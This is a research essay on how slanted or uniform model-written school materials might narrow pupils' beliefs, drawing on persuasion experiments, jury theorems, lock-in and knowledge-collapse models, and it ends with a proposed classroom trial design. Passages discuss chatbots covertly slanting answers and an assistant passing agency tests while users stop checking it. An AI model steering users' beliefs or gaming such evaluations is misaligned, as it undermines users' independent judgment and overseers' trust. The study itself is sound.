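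Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. This suggests that slant that people encounter in passing hardly accumulates.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, but this result combines the two. People who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may seldom mention economic policy, so the covert group probably received few arguments. The open conversation guaranteed that people received them, and it came at the end, so its effect had less time to decay. The small number is therefore good evidence of how much a slanted chatbot influences people in everyday use, but not of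 how much each slanted answer does.

The same distinction helps explain a puzzle in Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). Models out-persuade expert humans in experiments, but he finds no evidence that they are changing minds on a large scale elsewhere. One likely reason is that most people don't seek out political arguments from a machine. Pupils, however, have to read what their teacher hands out.

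### From one slanted worksheet to years of them

The curriculum studies are a better guide to model-written classroom materials than the eight-week study. They cover compulsory reading by young people who were still forming their views, with surveys several years after the lessons. They also compare one text with another, as a study of model-written material should. The eight-week study applies better to pupils who use a general chatbot at home, where a disputed topic comes up only if they raise it, though its adult participants probably had firmer views on economic policy than most teenagers do.

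Firm views can make a text's effect differ between groups of readers, as well as make it small. In *Historical Narratives and Political Behavior in the US*, Ramos-Toro and Voytas (2024) gave American adults short accounts of the country's racial history. A liberal account made liberals less satisfied with American institutions, while White conservatives stayed about as satisfied whichever account they read.

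But curricula have advantages that a slanted worksheet lacks. China's new politics content was on the college entrance exam, so students had a strong reason to study and remember it. Science students took a lower-stakes test on the material than humanities students, so comparing the two groups gives a rough check of how much exams matter. The new books raised the share of students who doubted free markets by 4 percentage points among science students and 21 among humanities students. For the belief that China is democratic, the effects were 0.21 and 0.51 standard deviations. These gaps are imprecise, and humanities students may simply care more about politics, but they suggest that a slant outside the tested content would have less effect. High stakes can't be the whole explanation, however, because trust in officials rose by 0.30 standard deviations even among science students.

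If pupils met a slant with an immediate effect of 0.14 throughout their schooling, the eight-week study suggests it would leave almost no effect, perhaps 0.03. The Chinese reform suggests an effect of up to about 0.25 on opinions that the lessons address directly, if the slant runs through a whole course. That is less than two of Shu's readings would produce if their effects added up, even though the Chinese course was backed by exams and, unlike latent slant, designed to persuade. If models wrote only a tenth of the course and the effect were proportional, 0.25 would fall to about 0.03.

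A plausible range for disputed opinions is therefore 0.03 to 0.25. The top of that range would still matter, because it is almost 0.2 points on Shu's scale, equivalent to nearly one pupil in five moving a full step, and it could affect a whole generation. The range doesn't apply to facts that pupils first learn at school, for which the evolution study suggests much larger effects.

Small effects in short experiments don't rule out the top of the range either. If a course of 60 lessons moves opinions by 0.2 and none of the effect fades, each lesson contributes about 0.003. An experiment would need more than a million people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably, so a test of a single lesson could find nothing even if the whole course had a substantial effect.

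The range also assumes that pupils keep encountering other sources, as even the Chinese students did through the internet. Under lock-in, where those sources have come to repeat the same slant, the range would be too low.

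## What a shared source does to a group over time

A shared source can make every learner more accurate and still make the group less accurate. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least 51 people are wrong together. Now suppose everyone copies a source that is right 90% of the time. Each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 90%, because all 101 votes are now the same.

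| People who copy the source | Average person's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 5 | 61% | 99% |
| 10 | 63% | 98% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% |
| 101 | 90% | 90% |

Correlated errors are mistakes that many people share because they relied on the same source. When nobody copies, about 40 people get a typical question wrong, but they are rarely the majority. When everyone copies, the whole group gets nine questions out of ten right and the tenth wrong.

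A little copying does no harm, and with five copiers the majority is right slightly more often than before, because a source this accurate should count for more than one vote. The best weight for an independent opinion is proportional to the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(p/(1 − p)). This is 2.20 for the source and 0.41 for each person, so the source should count for about 5.4 votes, far fewer than it gets with 20 copiers.

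The loss also disappears if the source is accurate enough. A source that is right 99% of the time would beat the independent majority's 98%, and a current model may well be that accurate on routine school facts. The majority's accuracy also helps only when people pool their answers. A pupil who sits an exam alone gains nothing from the combined judgment of a hundred classmates and should prefer the source. Correlated error matters more where people decide together, as in elections and juries, or where a few dissenters can prompt everyone else to check.

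### Condorcet's assumptions in a school

The example illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, which says that a majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that the question has two possible answers, one of them correct, that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another.

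None of these assumptions reliably holds in a school. Contested questions have no agreed right answer, and most pupils start out wrong on some factual questions. Many guess, for example, that the wood in a tree comes from soil. If 101 pupils each have an independent 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and a larger class would do worse. In such cases, an accurate shared source helps both the individual pupils and the group.

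Pupils with the same teacher and textbook don't form independent judgments, even if they never confer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes become correlated whenever they have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or even a hot room. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that shared evidence is normal in courtrooms and many expert panels. Adding jurors can correct individual misreadings of that evidence, but it can't help when the evidence misleads all of them.

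The 98% figure therefore overstates what schools could lose. If all pupils used one textbook, replacing it with an equally accurate model would leave the majority as reliable as before. If a fifth of the pupils used each of five textbooks, and each textbook was right 90% of the time with unrelated errors, at least three textbooks would be right on 99% of questions. Replacing those five with one model of the same accuracy would raise the majority's error rate from 1% to 10%, although no individual pupil would do worse.

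### Why a group might need dissent

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that dissent is valuable however few people share it, because an unpopular opinion may be true or may contain part of the truth that the popular one lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it hold the true opinion as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it. He applied this reasoning to schools, calling a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another" and accepting state schools only as one experiment among many competing ones.

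One could reply that learners should agree on settled facts, such as the boiling point of water. Mill accepted much of this. He expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as knowledge improved, and thought nothing could be said for the wrong side in mathematics. But he saw the end of a debate as a loss to learners, and wanted teachers to find a substitute that would make pupils face the difficulties of a question as a real opponent would. A chatbot can play that opponent whenever a teacher asks, but this would only partly have satisfied Mill, who wanted people to hear arguments from those who actually believe them.

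In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) found a different reason to want temporary disagreement. He simulated scientists who choose between two options and learn from their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. For example, an established treatment might cure half of patients and a new one slightly more. If early trials of the new treatment go badly by chance and every scientist hears about them at once, they may all abandon it, and then nobody collects the results that would reveal the mistake. If news travels more slowly, some scientists keep testing the new treatment long enough to discover that it is better. In some conditions, groups whose members knew less about one another's results were more reliable, though they took longer to agree.

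This result applies better to teachers than to their pupils, because pupils who learn established facts aren't running trials. If every teacher asks a model how to introduce fractions and gets the same method, few will try others, and teachers may never find out that a different method works better.

However, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) found that the effect holds in only a small part of the possible settings, where the problem is hard because the group is small, the data are scarce or the options are nearly equal. Real examples are also hard to find. Philosophers often cited research on stomach ulcers as a case in which scientists shared a mistaken result too quickly, but a later study of the historical literature disputed that account.

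Disagreement can also last too long. In a later paper, excerpted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman says that limiting information and giving people extreme starting views can each preserve useful diversity, but that doing both is worse than doing either alone. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* also warns of the harm done when a community is slow to agree on a theory that works. For schools, this is a reason to protect variety on open questions and in teaching methods, but not to leave some pupils with false beliefs, such as the belief that wood comes from soil.

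### How classroom text could reach later models

So far the source has stayed the same while people learned from it. A language model can also learn from the people it has taught:

1. A developer trains a model on human writing.
2. Teachers and pupils absorb some of the model's facts, emphases and wording.
3. They publish lesson plans, articles and posts, and rate chatbots' answers.
4. The developer trains the next model on that writing and those ratings.

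Most schoolwork drops out at the third step because it stays offline and never becomes training data. Materials that teachers post online can become training data, and so can whatever pupils write later as journalists or researchers. The loop through pupils may therefore take decades, while the loop through teachers could take a year or two.

Search can let a model repeat its own earlier answer without any retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) studies this in models that look up documents before they answer, in cases where a model wrote the documents. The paper also describes a case that is harder to detect, in which a writer asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then writes an article about them in her own words. Software that detects AI-generated text will not flag the article, but its substance is still the model's answer. Writers who all rely on Google's top results do something similar,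 but filling the web with such articles costs much less with AI.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that similar model outputs aren't a problem in themselves. They become one when models are so much easier to use than libraries and other sources that people seldom encounter what the models leave out.

The first concern about training on model-written text was its effect on the models, not on their readers. Shumailov and colleagues trained each new model on the output of the one before, in experiments released in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2024. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, summarizes the resulting decline, known as model collapse. Rare content disappears early, and later the output settles into a narrow range that no longer resembles the original data. In one example, a small model continued a passage about English church towers. By the ninth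 generation, it was listing jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Later work made this look much less inevitable. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that models avoid collapse if developers add model-written text to the original human data instead of replacing that data each time. Developers have no reason to throw away human writing they already have. Wright and colleagues' finding that newer models mostly make more varied claims than older ones also counts against a collapse in progress. A slower narrowing remains possible. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) cites work in which repeatedly training a model on its own output could improve it, but also pushed it toward a narrower range of behavior.

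### The lock-in hypothesis

Even if the models don't degrade, people and models might reinforce one another's mistakes. This could lead to lock-in, where a belief persists because the sources that could correct it now repeat it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea mathematically, simulates it and tests it on real conversations.

The proposed mechanism is double counting. Suppose a pupil has weak evidence that a strike was violent and mentions it to a chatbot. The developer trains the next version on such conversations, and that version tells her the strike was violent. If she treats this as independent confirmation, she counts her own evidence twice. The developer then trains the following version on her more confident statements.

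In the mathematical version, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number. The people keep receiving accurate but noisy measurements, and never talk to one another. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1,

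and are certain not to if the product is above 1. With 100 people and one AI, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1.

The number of users matters only if λ₁ stays the same as the group grows, in which case lock-in looks almost unavoidable for a chatbot with a billion users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each member of a larger group less weight. If the AI treats all its users together as one voice, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition for lock-in becomes λ₂ > 1. Beliefs then go wrong only if people trust the AI more than themselves, as some of the novices in Li's experiment did.

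The simulation used 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to play people with opinions taken from an internet debating forum. Another copy played an expert, but its only information was what the 100 believed. On all four topics, opinions bunched together near one end of the scale. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. But the simulated people got no new evidence and had nobody else to consult. Language models playing people also change their opinions more readily than real people do. When real Americans discussed policies with chatbots in Hewitt's experiment, their opinions didn't bunch together.

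For the real-world test, Qiu and colleagues analyzed a year of ChatGPT conversations from about 167,000 users of one website. They measured how varied the users' messages were on moral, political and religious matters. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of three dates when the site switched to an updated model. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

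An update changes many things besides what a model has learned from its users, such as its style and the tasks it does well, and any of these could change what people type. The researchers say they aren't certain what caused the drops. What people ask a chatbot is also weak evidence of what they believe. The paper proves that lock-in can happen under its assumptions, but its data show only a change in users' messages that is consistent with lock-in.

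### Knowledge collapse

Peterson uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. His example is a user who asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". That answer leaves out the other main schools of economic thought, though it isn't false.

He simulated 25 people who can pay full price for a piece of knowledge drawn from the whole range, or less for one from an AI that covers only the middle. They earn more when their contribution brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so they have a reason to seek out what the AI neglects. Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent contributions. Its distance from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, ended at 0.09 when the AI offered no discount, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. (The paper describes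 the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but it is 4.4 times.)

These numbers depend on severe assumptions. The simulated AI only produced output within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which in a bell curve leaves out about 45% of cases. When Peterson widened that to two standard deviations, the harm was minimal. Public knowledge kept getting worse only if each new generation assumed that what it inherited was the full range of knowledge. Without that assumption, the range narrowed once and then held steady.

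The generational assumption deserves the most attention in a school, because pupils take the range of views they meet there as a guide to what views exist. A fourteen-year-old who reads a model's page on the First World War doesn't know what it leaves out, as a historian would. The simulation has no data about real readers, though, and Peterson calls its picture of knowledge a metaphor.

### When answers replace effort

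Accurate answers could also weaken a group by giving its members less reason to work things out themselves. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that good decisions need both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation, and that effort produces both. A programmer who tracks down a strange bug fixes her own software and, if she posts the solution, helps everyone who meets the bug later. If an AI fixes it for her, she loses her main reason to investigate, and the community doesn't get her post.

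The three economists prove that the outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, or how strongly effort responds to its reward. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI advice reduces the stock of general knowledge but doesn't set off a self-reinforcing collapse. Above 4, general knowledge declines toward zero in a community that starts with too little of it, and in every community if the AI is accurate enough. An elasticity of 4 is high, since halving the reward for effort would cut effort to a sixteenth.

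Nobody knows the real figure. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the collapse is conditional, and that professional norms, curiosity and institutional duties can keep people working when the reward falls. Schools impose many such duties. Attendance is compulsory, and supervised exams reward pupils for what they can do without AI. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the economists' identical cohorts never overlap, so their society has no older people to pass on what they know. Real societies have both grandparents and teachers who do this.

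In the basic version, AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is no longer realistic. In an extension where AI adds some, the worst outcome is a smaller stock of knowledge rather than none. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* connects the problem to an older puzzle, Rogers' paradox, in which copying benefits the copier only while enough other people still learn for themselves.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT handles well. Some of the lost questions were probably repeats that added little. The studies show that people now contribute less to these two public stores of knowledge, but not that anyone's understanding has declined.

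The theory implies drastic policies. A summary from the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on AI that gives personal recommendations, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. A school could take the milder step of making pupils attempt a problem before the tutor helps.

### Fast updates and local sources

Another 2026 paper deals directly with retraining. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) assume that people repeatedly average their own beliefs with those of their contacts and of an AI. The AI's next output is

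ρ × its current output + (1 − ρ) × a weighted average of people's current beliefs,

so a low ρ means fast updating.

People listen more to their own group, which distorts beliefs even without AI. Suppose one group is twice as large as another and people are ten times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. By the paper's formulas, the larger group then has 78% of the influence on the final shared belief, rather than the two-thirds that would match its share of the population. An AI that learns from these beliefs can pass the distortion back to everyone. In this example, the AI always increases the distortion if more than 80% of its training weight is on the larger group. Favoring the smaller group in training helps only when the two groups are moderately separated.

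The main theorem assumes that developers don't know exactly how separated the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. If the AI updates slowly enough, some range of training weights improves beliefs in all the cases considered, but no such range exists if it updates too fast. Several local sources, each of which learns from the people who know its topic best, improve beliefs in every case, and replacing them with one global AI makes beliefs worse on at least one topic. These results are proofs about simplified groups and don't draw on data, but they give a reason to keep, say, a regional history textbook even when a general chatbot could write the same lesson.

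### Words people pick up from models

The clearest sign that people pick up models' habits is in vocabulary. In 2024, Yakura and colleagues transcribed about 280,000 talks from the YouTube channels of universities and other academic institutions. After ChatGPT's release, speakers used words it favors, such as "delve", more often than expected from earlier trends. Speech is better evidence than writing because ChatGPT may have edited a written text, but some speakers may have read from scripts it had edited.

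A second result suggests that people can drop such habits when they notice them. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts soon after commentators pointed it out in early 2024. Less conspicuous words that models favor, such as "significant", kept spreading. A slant in emphasis is more like "significant", because few readers would notice it.

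The talks show that step two of the loop happens for words, but using a word like "delve" doesn't mean that a speaker has changed her mind about anything. No comparable study has followed a model's claim about a disputed question into people's beliefs, then into their published writing, and then into a later model.

### What works against convergence

Competition between developers helps if their models make different mistakes. With three equally popular models, each right 90% of the time, the majority of users would be right on 97% of questions if the errors were unrelated, and on 90% if they were identical. Today's models give fairly similar answers, so the real figure is probably in between.

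Developers can also correct a model quickly. The finding that fast updates are dangerous concerns updates from beliefs the AI has already shaped, whereas a correction from an archive, a laboratory or a computer-checked proof brings in evidence from outside the loop. Qiu and colleagues likewise name fact-checking, and abilities that models gain independently of people, as forces against lock-in.

Rival accounts have also become very easy to produce, since a teacher can get three competing explanations of a war in a minute. But teachers tend to ask for an explanation without requesting alternatives, so they will often get only one unless the tool offers several by default. The same ease of production also lets websites publish thousands of copies of the standard account.

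Tailoring materials to each pupil makes the errors in a class less alike, which makes the majority view more accurate even if no individual pupil becomes more accurate. But it does little for a pupil whose materials only repeat her own opinions. Qiu and colleagues point out that personalization can replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, and their theorem allows for lock-in between an AI and a single user.

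### What developers promise

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published commitments to protect users' independent judgment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, OpenAI said models should help users make their own best decisions and not steer them with an agenda. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganizes the document around five values, including human agency.

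These commitments cover less than they seem to. The earlier version let users and the companies that build on OpenAI's models override most of its guidelines, so a school product may behave differently from ChatGPT. In March 2026, OpenAI defended deferring to instructions in this way by saying that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. That protects the freedom of whoever writes the instructions, which in a classroom is usually a vendor or a teacher rather than the pupil.

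Anthropic's constitution, a 2026 document describing the character and values the company wants its model Claude to have, addresses the group effect more directly. It says Claude should encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because a model that talks with so many people could influence society far more than any one person doing the same. It also says people can reasonably rely on a source such as a good encyclopedia, but their trust should depend on whether the source deserves it. This is close to the conditions for sensible deference that Hardwig and Zagzebski describe.

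Some people test whether models behave as promised. OpenAI says it checks its models against each principle in the Model Spec with a set of difficult prompts, and both companies' tests of political bias check some of the same behavior. Outside the companies, Sturgeon and colleagues built HumanAgencyBench (2025), which uses language models to write test requests and grade the responses on six kinds of support for users' agency, including whether an assistant encourages learning. They found low to moderate support overall, with large differences between developers.

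All these tests grade a model's answers. An assistant could give balanced, modest replies and pass every one of them while its users gradually stopped checking anything it told them. Neither company appears to have published a study that follows users for months to see whether they still judge claims for themselves.

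## How to measure the influence on belief

A study that followed learners for months would have to measure the materials, how teachers use them, and what learners believe afterwards separately, because any of these can change without the others. For example, teachers might add variety to repetitive worksheets before the lesson, and pupils might forget what a slanted worksheet said.

| What to measure | How |
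|---|---|
| Variety of the materials | Compare texts written for the same topic |
| Errors | Count false statements per page of the model's draft |
| Slant | Ask specialists about omissions, and each side whether the text states its view properly |
| Editing | Compare the model's draft with the handout that pupils receive |
| Average belief | Share of right answers, or average position on a disputed question |
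| Spread of beliefs | Effective number of answers, or standard deviation |
| Persistence | Repeat the test months later without AI |

The share of text that reaches pupils unedited is easy to calculate but can mislead. If a teacher corrects the only false sentence in a 40-sentence handout, 97.5% of the text is unchanged but the error is gone. Researchers should also record which errors and slanted passages survive. EdReports found that existing frameworks for judging AI products often cover privacy, safety, bias and transparency, but that there is no consistent way to tell whether AI strengthens learning or keeps a curriculum coherent.

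### Comparing the materials

No standard measure of variety exists either. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared the scores in use and recommends reporting three that overlap little: Self-BLEU, how often long phrases recur, and how far a compression program can shrink the texts, since repetitive text compresses well. All three measure wording, which is a poor guide to what a text claims. Consider three sentences from a science worksheet:

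- Most of the wood in a tree comes from the air.
- Most of the wood in a tree comes from the soil.
- Trees build their trunks largely out of carbon dioxide.

The sentences about air and soil contradict each other but share almost every word, so Self-BLEU would rate them as near copies. The sentence about carbon dioxide agrees with the one about air, but Self-BLEU would rate those two as very different. Embedding similarity should handle that pair better, but it would probably also give the contradictory pair a high score, because both sentences are about where wood comes from.

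Coding the texts by hand solves this problem if someone has created a category for the source of the wood. But coders record only what fits their categories, and they treat everything within a category as the same. Software that groups claims by meaning doesn't need predefined categories, but it also makes mistakes. Wright and colleagues estimate that their software left about 14% of claims out of groups they belonged in, which makes texts look more varied than they are.

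Researchers have to remove unusable material before calculating any of these scores, because random letters would score as more varied than any worksheet. For example, in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and ran the resulting programs, counting two as different only if they produced different outputs. By ordinary measures, models trained on human preferences often looked less varied than models without that training. But they also wrote many more programs that worked, and they produced more variety once broken programs were excluded.

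Suppose one model writes 100 math problems, of which 40 are solvable and all 40 are distinct. Another writes 90 solvable problems, of which 60 are distinct. The second model repeats itself more but gives a teacher more distinct problems to choose from, so a study should report both the share of usable problems and the variety among them.

Automatic filters need checking too. Tan and colleagues had three models judge whether each math problem was clear, solvable and relevant. In the 1,616 cases where their verdicts differed, human reviewers overturned the majority verdict 26% of the time. Problems that a filter removes should still count towards the error rate, since a pupil might have received them.

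Researchers also have to mask details such as names and numbers before comparing materials, so that they don't count the same problem with different details as a new one. This works in mathematics, but in history it would hide whether a worksheet on civil rights mentions Ida B. Wells. Researchers should mask a detail only if changing it would not affect what the pupil learns.

### Counting beliefs

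For a question with several possible answers, Shannon entropy measures how evenly people are spread across them. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of pupils who choose each answer, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The Shannon entropy of learners' answers, H, is zero when everyone agrees and highest when every answer is equally popular. Its exponential, exp(H), is the effective number of answers, the same measure that Wright and colleagues calculated for claims. A class with a score of 3 is as varied as one that splits evenly among three answers.

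Suppose 40% of pupils choose answer A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D. The entropy is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28, which gives e^1.28, or about 3.6, effective answers. After a term, the split is 70, 20, 7 and 3%, and the number of effective answers has fallen to about 2.4. Counting the different answers would miss the change, since pupils still give all four. Entropy also falls, but it is harder to interpret because it is logarithmic. If a group goes from four equally popular answers to eight, its answers become twice as varied, but its entropy rises by only half.

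The effective number is the same whichever answer is right, so it can't show whether the change was good. It needs to be paired with an accuracy score. It also helps to calculate the effective number among the wrong answers alone.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of answers | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| **If A is right:** pupils who are right | 40% | 70% |
| Effective number of wrong answers | 2.7 | 2.3 |
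| **If B is right:** pupils who are right | 30% | 20% |
| Effective number of wrong answers | 2.6 | 1.6 |

If A is correct, this mostly reflects successful teaching. With 70% of pupils right, the overall effective number of answers couldn't exceed 2.6, however the others answered. If B is correct, most of the class has made the same mistake. One would expect correlated error to reduce the effective number of wrong answers, although a common misconception could do the same without any shared source.

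The effective number of answers also depends on the group for which it is calculated. If everyone in one class chooses A and everyone in another chooses B, each class has one effective answer, but the two classes together have two. A study should therefore calculate the number both within each class and across all classes.

Small groups also tend to score too low, because nobody in them may hold the rarer views. Comparing groups of equal size mostly solves this when pupils choose from fixed options, but it may not when answers are open-ended, since a varied group has more rare answers left to find. Wright and colleagues dealt with the same problem in models' claims by estimating coverage, the share of all answers in the wider population that belong to types already seen. They then discarded claims at random from the better-covered sets until all had the same coverage. The coverage estimate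 depends mainly on how many answers appear only once. If 100 pupils give ten answers that appear once and five that appear twice, coverage is about 90%.

### Disputed questions

A test on a disputed question can score accuracy on the factual parts, such as whether the Seattle strikers were violent. Pupils can rate their agreement with a judgment, such as that unions should be free to shut down a city, from 0 to 100. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* recommends recording the strength of a belief as well as the side a person takes, because a pupil who moves from 90 to 60 has changed a good deal without changing sides.

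Ratings need two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the effective number of answers, because a polarized class can be further apart than another class and still hold fewer views. If half of a class answers 0 and half answers 100, the standard deviation is 50 and there are two effective answers. If the class divides evenly among 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, the standard deviation is about 35, but there are five effective answers.

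It would also be worth asking pupils for the best reason they know for the view they reject. Two classes can have the same average and spread of beliefs even if one converged after a serious debate and the other never encountered the alternative, and the pupils' answers would help to tell these classes apart.

### The missing trial

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 papers collected by October 2025 and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. None of those 20 papers measured effects on pupils in American schools, and much of the research covered adults, short sessions or immediate results.

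Newer projects measure more outcomes, but still not how much learners' beliefs vary. In March 2026, OpenAI announced a Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative to follow learners over time. It tracks persistence, motivation and creative problem-solving, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026). These outcomes are useful, but a pupil could improve on all three and still hold the same false belief as everyone else. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking*, from August 2026, describes a randomized experiment with Bocconi University in which more than 1,000 students worked on a real-world assignment. The experiment is a helpful template because it examined the originality of the students' work as well as its quality, but it did not examine their beliefs.

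A trial could measure the influence on belief by randomly assigning classes to three groups. For a term, one group would use materials written by a single model, another would use materials from several models, and the third would use human-written materials, all on the same topics. Teachers could edit the materials as they normally would, and researchers would keep both the original and edited versions. Pupils would take a test without AI before the term, at the end of it and six months later. The questions would not repeat the materials' wording.

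The group with several models tests whether competition between developers protects variety. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) gives some reason to hope so, but its evidence comes from models trained on one another's output, not from pupils. The models should rotate within each class, because if each class had its own model, its pupils would still share a single source and variety would grow only between classes.

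Giving different handouts to pupils in the same class would miss much of the effect, though it would be cheaper, because classmates talk and the teacher leads one discussion for all of them. If a slanted handout moved its readers by 0.14 standard deviations and classmates with the other handout picked up half of that, the trial would find a difference of only 0.07. Those classmates might also question an error that a class with a single handout would have accepted, which would weaken the effect the trial was meant to measure. *Intraclass Correlation Values for Planning Group Randomized Trials in Education* gives a similar reason for assigning whole classes or schools, which is that many interventions work by changing the conditions a group shares.

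### How many classes it would take

To detect a difference between two averages, each group needs roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

learners. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For d = 0.14, the effect of GPT-4o's latent slant in Shu's experiment, n is about 800.

That assumes every pupil provides independent evidence, but classmates share a teacher and a neighborhood. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of all variation that lies between classes rather than within them. With classes of m pupils, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For classes of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so each study group needs about 2,700 pupils, or 110 classes, and three groups need about 330 classes.

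The 0.1 is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. *Between-School Variation in Students' Achievement, Motivation, Affect, and Learning Strategies* (Brunner, Keller and colleagues, 2018) reports the correlation within schools for 15-year-olds in 81 countries. The median was 0.04 for feelings and motivation, such as interest in science, and 0.40 for test scores.

| Intraclass correlation | Factor | Classes of 25 per group |
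|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (typical of feelings and motivation) | 1.96 | 63 |
| 0.10 (assumed) | 3.4 | 109 |
| 0.40 (typical of achievement) | 10.6 | 339 |

Opinions on disputed questions are probably closer to the top row and factual knowledge to the bottom one. For knowledge, adjusting for pupils' backgrounds would greatly reduce the number of classes needed. In Brunner's data, sex, immigration background and family status explained a median of 67% of the differences in achievement between schools and 6% of those within them. With adjustments that good, a study would need about 125 classes instead of 339.

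Assigning whole schools to one group or the other would stop teachers from swapping worksheets across groups. This needn't reduce precision much if several classes take part in each school. Mulolli et al. found in data from four American states that test scores usually vary more between teachers in the same school than between schools, and including several teachers averages out part of that variation.

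Changes in spread are harder to detect than changes in the average. If beliefs follow a bell curve, detecting a 10% fall in variance takes about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.9)² ≈ 2,800

learners per group before any allowance for classes. Clustering adds less here than one might fear. If classes differ only in their averages, the factor uses the square of the correlation and is just 1.24, which makes 3,500 pupils or 140 classes. Some classes surely also disagree more than others, so the real number would be higher.

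A 10% fall is a reasonable target. In the earlier example of pupils who gave a source a weight of 0.3, replacing many sources with one lowered the variance by about 16%. Research on creative work also points to modest effects. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer that combined 61 estimates from 19 studies. It found that AI use made people's ideas more alike, and that the effect was small but statistically significant.

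A trial with 110 classes per group is feasible, since the one in Turkey had 193 teachers in two groups. But the effect at the end of term may not be the one that matters. If the effect halved to 0.07 within six months, detecting it would take about 435 classes per group. Detecting an effect of 0.03, the bottom of the plausible range for years of latent slant, would take about 2,400 per group.

Researchers can save money by giving every class both kinds of material. Each class might study six topics from model-written handouts and six from human-written ones, with the topics assigned at random. Permanent differences between classes would then largely cancel out, and all the pupils in a room would still share the same text. But no class would use only one source throughout, so this design suits a first trial better than a study of how effects accumulate.

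### What could go wrong

The model may change during the term. Researchers can avoid this by generating all the materials beforehand, but then they test a version that schools may have stopped using by the time the results appear. A sensible compromise is to repeat the much cheaper analysis of the materials for each major new model, and to rerun the trial only if variety, errors or slant have changed a lot.

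Pupils in the comparison classes will also use AI. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on education, cites a survey of 5,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries, 79% of whom had used AI for homework. A trial can't realistically forbid this use, but it can record it. If model-written text made up 70% of one group's reading and 20% of the other's, a difference in beliefs of 0.07 would suggest an effect of 0.14 for a complete switch to model-written text, assuming the effect is proportional to its share of reading. The trial would still directly measure the effect of the text schools hand out, which they can control.

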